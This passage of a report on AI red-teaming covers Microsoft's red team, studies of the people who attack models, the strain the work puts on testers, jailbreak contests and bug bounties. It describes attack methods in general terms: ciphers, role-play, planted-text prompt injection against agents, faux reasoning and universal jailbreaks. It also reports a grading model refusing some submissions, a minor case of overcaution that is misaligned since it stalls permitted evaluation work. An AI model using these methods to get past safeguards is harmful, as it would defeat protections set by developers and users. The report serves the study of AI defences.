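In a break-fix cycle, the attackers hand over their findings and wait for a new version. In a purple team, the red team's attackers and the blue team's defenders work on the same system continually. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may make attacks harder than a single round of red-teaming would, partly because a repair can introduce a new fault. An attacker who sees the repair on the same day can test it before the company builds anything else on it.

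In a purple team, attackers who help design a defence may come to share its designers' assumptions and be slower to look for attacks that would embarrass their colleagues. Microsoft used a separate red team for Phi-3. That process was slower but kept the attackers independent. A large company could use both, with purple teams for daily work and a separate team before a major release.

In August 2026, Microsoft opened a customer preview of Project Perception, an automated version of the idea for general computer security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. Its red agents look for attack routes, its blue agents decide which findings matter, and its green agents make repairs. It would find the outdated video component more easily than the fault in the chatbot, since a repair agent can install an update but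 has no comparable fix for a tactless reply.

### More products than the team can test

The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release. If each operation covers slightly more than one product, as in the team's first 80 operations, the team tests roughly one product for every 20 Microsoft reviews. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two periods overlap only partly and many of the reviews may concern minor features.

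By October 2024, the team had tested more products than it had run operations, which left few operations for retesting old products. It probably did retest some, since one operation can cover several products, but it can't have run a new operation after every update to each. At Microsoft, continuous red-teaming in the strict sense must therefore come mostly from automation and the product teams.

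The AI Red Team responded to the growth by building PyRIT, a free toolkit that automatically generates attacks and scores the replies. A later section considers its use by smaller organisations. The developers of Microsoft's image generators also built their own testing platform after releasing their first model in 2025, because they considered it "neither scalable nor sustainable" to rely only on human experts.

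Microsoft reserves the central team for new technologies and uses that could do serious harm. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software uses the answers to decide which requirements apply. This seems a sensible way to ration scarce testers, but it depends on someone recognising the risk at the start. The video application might not have looked dangerous on a form, because its fault was in an old component and had little to do with the product's purpose.

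Specialists are harder to add than software. One bioweapons expert can't work on two operations at once, and a psychologist who reads only English can't judge how a chatbot comforts someone in Telugu. Microsoft therefore buys some outside expertise. Over the past year it used ten firms with general experience in AI risk and red-teaming, and eight more firms and government institutes with deep knowledge of dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A later section covers its agreements with the institutes.

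Microsoft's researchers haven't settled how far automation can replace these specialists. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), which describes a workshop involving Microsoft Research, presents the field as having a central tension between doing more testing and keeping human expertise.

### Who fixes what the red team finds

The AI Red Team only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams, which have the staff and money to make them. Microsoft calls red-teaming the first step and relies on other groups to measure the risks, reduce them and decide whether a product is ready.

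Keeping the two jobs apart protects the red team's independence. Its members have no release date to meet and don't have to defend a design they helped create. They can also move to the next product instead of spending months on repairs, which matters when so many products are waiting.

A good finding by the red team may not lead to a fix. A product team near its release date may add a filter that blocks the red team's examples but leaves the weakness in place. The product team may also be unable to fix the weakness itself. An application's developers can routinely update a video component, but a chatbot's poor response to a user in distress may come from the training of a model that another team or company built. The developers can then change only the instructions and filters around the model, and ask its owner to fix the rest.

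Harmful content is also harder to report to a product team than a security flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a prompt may produce a harmful reply only some of the time, that nobody may know why, and that people disagree about how bad it is. A product manager can dispute a finding on any of these grounds more easily than one showing that a server revealed its internal files. The manager is more likely to accept the finding if the red team reports how often the failure occurred and includes a specialist's explanation of the harm.

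Microsoft may well make a named person responsible for each repair, as Google does, but neither its 100-product report nor its 2026 transparency report gives the share of the red team's findings that product teams repaired, or how long the repairs took. Those figures would be a better measure of the programme's value than the number of operations.

The division between Microsoft's red teams creates another gap. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) reports that the AI Red Team and the company's conventional red team remain separate, although they work together more closely now that agents combine the risks each team handles. Either team could have dealt with the outdated video component, and each can easily leave such faults to the other.

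Outsiders have found serious flaws in products that the AI Red Team had covered. Siva Kumar wrote in 2025 that the team had tested every flagship Copilot, yet Microsoft 365 Copilot still had the email flaw that Aim Labs found. This shows that products still need red-teaming after release, even when a mixed team has tested them beforehand. One missed flaw doesn't make the programme ineffective, and nobody outside Microsoft can count the flaws that the team caught first.

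### The External Red Team Alliance

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a plan to bring in more people from outside the company. EXTRA will give gifts to university laboratories and set up a network of specialists to take part in red-teaming. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, argues that finding many of the most dangerous failures requires specialist knowledge, languages or regional understanding that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

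The gifts went to 18 laboratories on six continents. They are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't require the researchers to study its products or deliver particular results. Some of the laboratories study how attackers could manipulate or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders.

Two universities have announced how much they received. Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington, which studies digital safety in people's relationships and daily lives, received $25,000 through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative (Pistorius, 2026). NYU (2026) announced the same amount for a group that works on the longer-term risks of language models. If all 18 laboratories received $25,000 each, the total would be $450,000.

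The two known gifts, of $25,000 each, are small compared with the need Siva Kumar describes. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Red-teaming Bootcamp* (2025) records a $100,000 grant, four times the size of each gift, for a single summer course on AI red-teaming. A laboratory could use $25,000 to pay for computing time or part of a student's work, but would struggle to run a continuous testing programme on it. The money may go further in countries where research costs less.

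The absence of conditions lets the researchers publish findings that Microsoft would dislike, but it doesn't remove every tie to the company. Emily Tseng, who leads the Washington laboratory, had recently finished a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's work on AI safety. That experience probably makes her better at the research, but someone with no connection to Microsoft would be more detached.

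The programme's terms also allow a laboratory to accept an unrestricted gift and never attack a Microsoft product. The gifts may produce better methods in a few years, but they don't provide the specialists the AI Red Team needs for an operation next month, such as a Telugu-speaking doctor.

The specialist network is meant to fill that gap and matches the stated need much more closely. Microsoft says it will include researchers, practitioners and regional experts who know particular languages, cultures, technical fields or types of attack. In the announcement, Microsoft doesn't say how many people will join, what it will pay them or how much access they will have to unreleased products. A specialist who gets a finished chatbot for two days can report offensive answers, but joining at the planning stage could let them tell the team about a harm that nobody at Microsoft had thought to test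 for.

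## The people who do the attacking

In late 2022, few companies had a red team for language models, and many of the people who attacked ChatGPT did so in their own time and posted the results online. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski conducted interviews between December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who attacked language models. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others. They also invited interviewees to attack a model on a shared screen and explain what they were doing.

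The interviewees were mixed in almost every way except gender. They included professors, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, while two had gone no further than high school, one had dropped out of community college and one was self-taught. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, but only four agreed to take part. Most interviewees attacked models for fun and a few for a living, though many also worried about the harm these systems could do.

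Inie and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Some interviewees wrote their requests in computer code or a cipher. Others used persuasion, for example by starting with a harmless request and asking for a little more each time. Fiction was also popular. Interviewees invented worlds with different ethics, gave the model a character to play, or asked for forbidden information as a poem. Some kept regenerating the reply until they got one they wanted.

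Much of this description is now out of date. Inie and colleagues defined red-teaming as manual work, but Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and 190 of them are automated. Ciphers and role-play templates almost never worked in Franco's tests of recent Anthropic models. One interviewee's suspicion that prompt injection was past its peak by the end of 2022 proved badly wrong.

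Poor record-keeping is probably still a problem. Most interviewees had no system for recording their prompts or the model's replies, although many thought they should have one. A continuous programme needs a record of old attacks to turn them into regression tests.

The interviews show that people from very different backgrounds can break models, but not whether those backgrounds led them to find different faults. Inie and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which 92 people tried to jailbreak language models. People without specialist training succeeded, but those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. So a doctor or linguist can probably learn to attack a model, but may need time or help to catch up.

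### What computer scientists look for

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of attacks. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, so they cared about efficiently finding ones that worked. The other two, who came from language processing, saw it as detecting offensive or contradictory replies.

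Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts. Both of the people from language processing were among the three who studied longer conversations. The sample is tiny, but even a difference in training within computer science may change what people test. Testing only single prompts would miss many of the failures that Microsoft looked for when its testers posed as users in distress, because those failures develop over several turns.

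The study included nobody from outside computer science, so it can't show whether a psychologist would have been more likely to insist on longer conversations. An engineer might also have insisted on them if a manager had asked. The study may also be weak evidence about company red teams, since only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to an interview.

### Matching testers to the groups under attack

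Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of people's backgrounds directly in *STAR*. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. Software generated instructions for each conversation that specified a rule to break, how aggressively to attack and what kind of use to imitate. The tester chose the topic. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group, defined by race, gender or both.

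The researchers assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to outsiders. They normally gave the conversations to raters from the group, but had outsiders rate some for comparison. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if group membership made no difference.

| | Group members | Outsiders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
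| Raters who said the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Group membership clearly affected how people judged hate speech, but had no clear effect on their success as attackers. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more willing to excuse a reply because it came with a disclaimer.

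A rater who flags more replies isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no independent standard for what counts as hateful. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to judge it. This is reasonable, but it depends on a view about whose judgement should count, which no success rate can confirm.

*STAR* gives much less support to the wider claim about professional specialists. Doctors and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields, but the published comparisons cover only race and gender, so they don't show whether a doctor catches dangerous advice that a layperson would miss. All the participants lived in the United States and attacked in English, so the study didn't test the value of speakers of other languages. Microsoft's trial with Phi-3.5 provides some discouraging evidence on that point.

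### Equal success rates can hide different faults

Two attackers with the same success rate may find entirely different faults. Let eᵢ be the chance that the existing team finds fault i, and sᵢ the chance that a new member finds it. If those chances are independent, the new member adds on average

Σ sᵢ × (1 − eᵢ)

new faults, where Σ means the sum over all the faults in the system. Suppose a chatbot has one security fault and one medical fault. An engineer has a 90% chance of finding the first and no chance of finding the second. Another engineer with the same skills would add 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09 of a fault on average. A doctor with only a 30% chance of finding the medical fault, and no chance of finding the other, would add 0.3. The doctor is the weaker attacker but the better addition to the team.

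*STAR* reports how often attackers broke a rule, not how many distinct faults each group found, so it can't show whether matched attackers add anything. A fair test would give a mixed team and a team of engineers the same hours and the same instructions. Judges who didn't know which team had produced each conversation would count the distinct faults. Neither *STAR* nor the two interview studies did this.

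Evidence on teams that combine people and software has a similar gap. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, and Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with a crowd of people, but neither reported how well people and software did together.

### How much the instructions matter

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those in Anthropic's 2022 collection and in chats that real users had flagged for undesired behaviour. They used software to sort the conversations into 20 groups by similarity, then labelled the groups by hand. The table shows four of these groups as a share of each collection.

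| Topic | Anthropic | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 25% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 1% | 30% |

Anthropic's crowdworkers were free to choose what to attack, and they often asked for help with something malicious. The *STAR* testers covered bias and medicine much more heavily because their instructions told them to. Neither group spent much time on advice and recommendations, the largest category of user complaints. The comparison is imperfect because some users may have flagged answers that were merely unhelpful, and the collections came from different models. Still, complaints are a cheap source of ideas for a team that hasn't hired anyone yet.

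Instructions also affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions written for human red-teamers and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the three levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and help with making one particular poison. The same attacking model produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions against each of five target models, 22,500 in all.

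The most general and the most specific descriptions worked better than those in between, and short and long instructions worked better than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, while those that defined the harm had lower ones. The attackers were language models, and people may respond differently, since they can ask what an instruction means or ignore it. The experiment also held the attacker's expertise constant, so it doesn't directly show who should be on a team. But the results are a good reason to distrust any comparison between teams that worked from different instructions.

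Good instructions may reduce the number of specialists a company needs. Specialists who only review transcripts can't judge attacks that nobody tried, but they could fill part of that gap by helping to write the list of harms for other people or software to test. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025) recommended a similar approach for automated tools, in which experts from different fields supply the first examples. Google already tests its Chrome agent in much this way.

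This arrangement would lose some of what specialists offer. A psychologist talking to a chatbot can notice an odd reply and follow it up in a direction nobody had planned. Weidinger and colleagues themselves warn that fixed instructions may get in an expert's way, and suggest that experts treat them as a starting point.

### The case for literary scholars

*For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) makes a different argument for widening the team. Shoemaker wants literary scholars to take part in interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its output, and suggests red teams as one place to do it. He argues that computer scientists mostly interpret a model to correct its failures, while literary scholars interpret language for other reasons and in other ways.

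His main example is "glitch tokens", strings of characters that made GPT-3 models insult users or give bizarre answers. Two researchers, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, traced some of these strings to usernames, game logs and computer code. The leading explanation is that developers included the strings in the model's vocabulary, but the strings never appeared in its training data, so the model never learned how to handle them.

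The researchers had been treating closeness in the model's internal map of words as closeness in meaning. The discussion that followed raised doubts about whether that works in the latest models. Shoemaker thinks scholars of language would be well placed to find a better way to describe it. But Rumbelow and Watkins found the strings without a team of literary scholars, and the example doesn't show that such a team would have found more, nor does Shoemaker promise that it would. He also concedes that these scholars would be complicit in work that companies use for profit, since any failure they publish may help train the next model.

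The attacks themselves are better evidence that the humanities and social sciences are relevant to red-teaming. Many of the strategies that Inie and colleagues recorded depend on genre, character and persuasion. One interviewee had performed improvised comedy and treated attacking models as another kind of performance. Inie and colleagues also cite Zeng and colleagues, who built an automated attacker from a list of persuasion techniques drawn from the social sciences. The attacker outperformed algorithm-based jailbreak methods.

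Zeng's attacker shows that a team can turn knowledge from another field into reusable software without employing the expert permanently. But when Feffer and colleagues looked for an attack method in 2026, they found that this one no longer worked on the models they were testing. A company that relies on an expert's old list of techniques will eventually need a new list.

### What specialists cost and where they disagree

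The *STAR* project paid for 3,236 hours of work, split almost equally between attacking and judging. That work would cost about $81,000 at an illustrative $25 an hour, or about $485,000 at $150 an hour, which is closer to what a physician might charge. A company that repeated the work after every new model would struggle to justify the higher price without evidence that the specialists found more problems.

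Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, write that companies often offer outside experts prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money. This lowers the cost of one round of testing but is a poor basis for a continuous programme, because an expert who works for prestige has little reason to keep coming back.

Paying people for their judgement doesn't guarantee agreement either. The *STAR* raters' agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, and about whether a chatbot is to blame when a tester has tricked it. When two raters disagreed strongly, the researchers gave both explanations to a third person, who wrote a separate judgement, and kept all three judgements. This preserves the reasons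 for a disagreement, which a majority vote would discard, but it adds to the cost.

More expertise wouldn't resolve many of these disputes, because they are about what the company's rule means. The company has to decide, for example, whether its chatbot may write a story about a racist. Expertise should help more with technical questions, where ordinary raters may not know how dangerous an answer is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters sometimes gave harm scores 100 points apart to prompts that differed only in wording. Expert raters might be more consistent, but that result had no expert comparison group.

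Most specialists also lack practice in attacking models. A doctor who asks a chatbot for dangerous advice once and gets a refusal might wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe. An experienced red-teamer working with the doctor could get past the refusal, and the doctor could then recognize a harmful answer. On present evidence, a company with a small budget should probably spend it first on skilled attackers, then on specialists to help choose which harms to test for and to review a sample of the replies. This recommendation rests mainly on *STAR*, which found that people's backgrounds clearly affected how they rated replies but made no clear difference to their attacks. A good trial of mixed teams could overturn it.

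### The strain of the work

Red-teamers who look for a model's worst output have to read what they find. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate online content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. Some reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant wariness. Those who spent more hours a day on the material without a break tended to sleep worse (correlation 0.43). Those hours account for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep and may not have caused the poor sleep.

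Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of them did other content work too. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on this material, while most of the full group spent 30 to 40. The sleep figures therefore apply more to content moderators than to red-teamers.

Red-teamers also have to imagine causing harm, which moderators mostly don't. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn their language, then used it against a model. Zhang and colleagues found that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at the job. They call this moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. Another interviewee preferred a prepared list of prompts because somebody else had thought of them. Written instructions like those in *STAR* might give the same relief.

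People may feel distress even when they know their victim isn't real. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a woman they knew was computer-generated. They showed less stress when she communicated only by text. The experiment shows stress during the task but not lasting harm. Red-teaming also doesn't affect everyone in the same way, since Anthropic's crowdworkers generally felt positive about the work.

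Having testers assess attacks on their own group can make the strain worse. A Black woman who rates hate speech for a project like *STAR* will spend her shift reading abuse of Black women. One of Zhang's interviewees wanted diverse teams but warned about the long-term effect of repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group. Strain may also make the testing less reliable, because a rater who no longer notices an insult won't report it. Another interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a person's judgement.

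Automation could mean that people see less disturbing material, but Pendse and colleagues suggest that the material they still see may be the strangest and worst. Gillespie and colleagues fear that companies will then spend less on supporting the people who remain.

### Protections and insecure work

Pendse and colleagues take most of their proposed protections from other jobs. Actors who play disturbing characters have routines for stepping out of the role and talk about the experience afterwards. Red-teamers could do the same after a session and use separate accounts for attacks and ordinary messages. Conflict photographers learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and limit their exposure when these appear. Managers could also vary assignments, as some social work agencies do with caseloads, and tell red-teamers which safety features their findings led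 to.

The best evidence on these measures comes from content moderators. Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those who had access to mental health services. Those who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek therapy, so this doesn't show that therapy is useless. The findings are still a reason to pay for peer support, which Pendse and colleagues recommend, though they offer no trial of any of these measures with red-teamers.

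In Zhang's survey, everyone had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Low use does not necessarily mean that the work is safe, because workers may stay away for fear that their employer will hear what they say, or because they can't spare the time. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the organisers of one red-teaming event for taking it as a sign of safety that nobody used the on-call therapists.

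Contract workers have more to lose by complaining. They may have no health insurance through the job, and non-disclosure agreements can stop them from describing the work in public. Companies also outsource some of this work, often overseas, where it is harder to trace who does it and to enforce their rights. More than three-quarters of the respondents to Zhang's survey were full-time employees, so conditions for the least secure workers could be worse than it suggests. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research helped write *AURA* and both of the other papers on strain, which rely on *AURA* for much of what they report about red-teamers. The three papers are therefore not independent confirmation of one another.

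Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body like the American actors' union, which provides health insurance to members who earn enough from separate jobs. Such a body could also bargain for paid recovery time after sessions. Permanent jobs would solve more of the problem. A company that tests continuously has a practical reason to offer them, because a contractor who leaves after one project takes with them the knowledge of which attacks nearly worked, and the next person has to start again.

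## Public contests, bug bounties and outside researchers

A company can also get help from people it doesn't employ by holding a contest, offering a reward to anyone who reports a fault, or inviting a few outsiders to work with its own staff. Researchers who attack models without an invitation take the largest risks.

The best-known early contest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,200 people attacked models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions. One task was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Fifty minutes is enough to find a simple jailbreak but leaves little time for the patient rewriting of prompts that later contests rewarded.

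### Almost 2,000 people against 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues at the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants attacked agents in 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a set of rules and a goal for the attacker. One goal was to make a medical clerk disclose another patient's records. Another was to make a sales agent sell at least 1,250 vials of insulin for $350 or more each, ten times the legal limit.

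Entrants could talk to the agent or plant text in material it would read. They didn't know which of the 22 models they were attacking, and some of those models were not yet on the market. New scenarios appeared each week. Software judged the attempts, and entrants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Entrants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model.

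Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues report a higher average success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which can contain many attempts. The table gives their rates for each kind of violation.

| Violation | Planted text | Direct conversation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
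| Adopting a forbidden objective | none | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Doing something the rules forbid | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Every kind together | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

Attacks using planted text succeeded nearly five times as often as attacks through conversation. Entrants pursued a different mix of goals with each method, which may explain some of the gap, but planted text also succeeded much more often within each category where they used both.

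Attacks that beat the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too. One template, with only the harmful request changed each time, succeeded on 58% of the target behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with models from Cohere and Meta. A fault in one company's model may therefore also exist in other companies' models.

One of the most common strategies in the contest was what Zou and colleagues call faux reasoning, which resembles the fake chain-of-thought attacks from GPT-Red's training. OpenAI helped sponsor the contest, but according to Constantin, its team had never seen such attacks until GPT-Red found them. The two kinds of attack may differ in detail, but their similarity suggests that a company can pay for outside findings and still fail to pass them on to the staff who need them.

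After the contest, the organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. One attempt produced 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models. Two of the models that failed hadn't been in the contest. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private, so that developers couldn't train against it, and to add attacks from later contests. That would avoid some of the problems of a static test set. The published results stop at the benchmark, so outsiders can't tell which faults the sponsors repaired.

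### Anthropic's eight questions

Anthropic's contest tested one safeguard in depth, the pair of filters around Claude that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks Claude's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. A language model generated the training examples for both from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

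The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a task such as making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with most of them.

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. It offered them up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, but nobody succeeded. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let up to 128 more word fragments through after the filter had flagged a reply. A test of the filter alone would have missed that error. The prototype refused too many harmless requests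 to be practical.

The public round ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline universal, because the attacker had to supply parts of an answer and make substantial changes for some questions.

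The most successful entrants used ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of suspicious ones, and prompt injection. Ciphers and role-play had almost no effect when used as fixed disguises in Franco's later tests, so the entrants' ability to adapt them probably mattered more than the techniques themselves.

Anthropic opened the contest without cash prizes. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 to the four winners, one of them a team of two. That averages about $15 an hour across all the entrants' work, but 335 of the 339 earned nothing.

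Anthropic left the filters unchanged during the contest so that entrants could study a fixed target, and said it would use the results in later versions. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such version, with filters that check a reply together with the request that produced it. This is a sensible response to ciphers, since a coded reply may look harmless alone. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a full universal jailbreak. People spent more than twice as many hours on the public contest, where the first complete success came only on the sixth day.

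### What a contest measures

Neither contest shows how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. People who are good at jailbreaking are more likely to enter, which raises the success rate, but a criminal with a working attack has a good reason to stay away. Anthropic's results list 339 participants and show all 339 passing the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out people who tried and passed no questions.

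A single entrant can decide a contest's result. If only 50 of those 339 had taken part, chosen at random, the group would have had an 85% chance of excluding the person who found the universal jailbreak. Anthropic could then have reported that no one had found one, even though the filters were just as weak. The contest's length also mattered, because a five-day contest would have ended without a winner.

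Entrants also learn during a contest. OpenAI's o3 joined the agent contest late, after entrants had practised on the other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Comparing o3 with a model attacked in the first week is unfair, even though both faced the same entrants under the same rules.

Prizes affect what entrants look for. Rewarding the number of successes, as the agent contest partly did, encourages people to repeat an easy attack across many scenarios. A prize for the first universal jailbreak focuses people on one difficult problem and gives them little reason to report anything less. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first test aimed only at universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a gap. Willison has a point,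 especially if an attacker can easily find the few missing answers elsewhere. But Anthropic's definition fits the danger it was trying to measure, and its researchers disclosed that attackers in the invited round had extracted some harmful information.

Anthropic graded submissions by having Claude compare each reply with one from a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes, and it rechecked the two entrants who had stopped one level short of the end. The grader also helped the attackers, who learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory.

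The most reliable result of a contest is therefore a working attack. A failure to find one depends heavily on who took part, how long they spent and what they could win, and it applies only to the version they attacked.

### A standing offer

A bug bounty is a company's promise to pay outsiders for each valid fault they report. It usually has no closing date, so it can cover a product through every update, which suits continuous red-teaming better than a week-long contest. But the company must decide in advance what counts as a fault and then assess whatever outsiders report, whereas contest organisers can set eight questions and grade the answers.

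OpenAI initially excluded model safety issues from the bug bounty it opened in 2023, which had a top reward of $20,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that the company excluded them because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can repair a faulty login page and close the report, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time, and training the model against one wording may leave many others that still work.

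OpenAI had paid bug bounties for 209 reports by March 2025, about nine a month, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. That month the company raised its top reward to $100,000, as it announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). It now has three programmes, each covering different kinds of fault.

| Programme | Main faults covered | Who can take part | Top reward |
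|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Conventional security flaws | Independent researchers | $172,000 with bonuses |
| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | Anyone who applies through the public programme | $7,500 at launch |
| Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological dangers | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 |

The $172,000 figure dates from November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, explains that critical flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other core products now earn up to $30,000, while exceptional ones earn up to $100,000 before bonuses. That $100,000 maximum hasn't changed since March 2025. The larger change is for medium, high and critical flaws, where the midpoints of the reward ranges rose more than fourfold on average.

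Good reports earn a multiple of the basic reward because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the fault. OpenAI also added a five-level loyalty scheme and short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features. Loyalty bonuses encourage outsiders to return to the same product, which they otherwise have little reason to do. The new reward ranges also apply to reports awaiting a decision, and OpenAI will make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days.

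OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. It covers prompt injections that make a victim's agent leak information or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least half the time. Reliable attacks are easier to check, but an injection that works one time in ten is still dangerous, because if 10,000 users' agents read it, about 1,000 will follow it.

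OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials, which matters for attacks with success rates near the 50% threshold. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, while one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A researcher with a borderline attack should run many more than ten trials.

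The public programme still excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for faults outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The 2023 objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, since OpenAI may pay nothing for a serious fault with no obvious fix.

OpenAI (2026) handles the most dangerous jailbreaks through the Bio Bounty Program, which it made permanent in July. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and will keep testing new models, beginning with GPT-5.6. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable for a method of extracting instructions for biological weapons, but it means the public may not learn whether anyone has won the reward.

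The size of a reward affects which faults people look for. A researcher who works for money will start only if

s × a × B > h × w

where s is the chance of finding a fault, a is the chance that the company accepts the report and nobody sent it earlier, and B is the reward. The work takes h hours, each worth w to the researcher. Suppose s is 20% and a is 50%. A $7,500 reward then has an expected value of $750, which pays for 15 hours at $50 an hour, while a $30,000 reward pays for 60. These chances are invented, but OpenAI's prices do favour conventional security flaws over hijacked agents. A vague definition of a fault also discourages research by reducing a, even if the advertised reward is large.

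AI tools reduce h, with mixed results. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, split its bounty into public and private programmes after receiving many AI-generated reports. Someone has to read each report to find out whether it is worthless. A private programme saves that work, but it may shut out newcomers, including doctors or linguists who have never reported a software flaw.

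### Invited attackers

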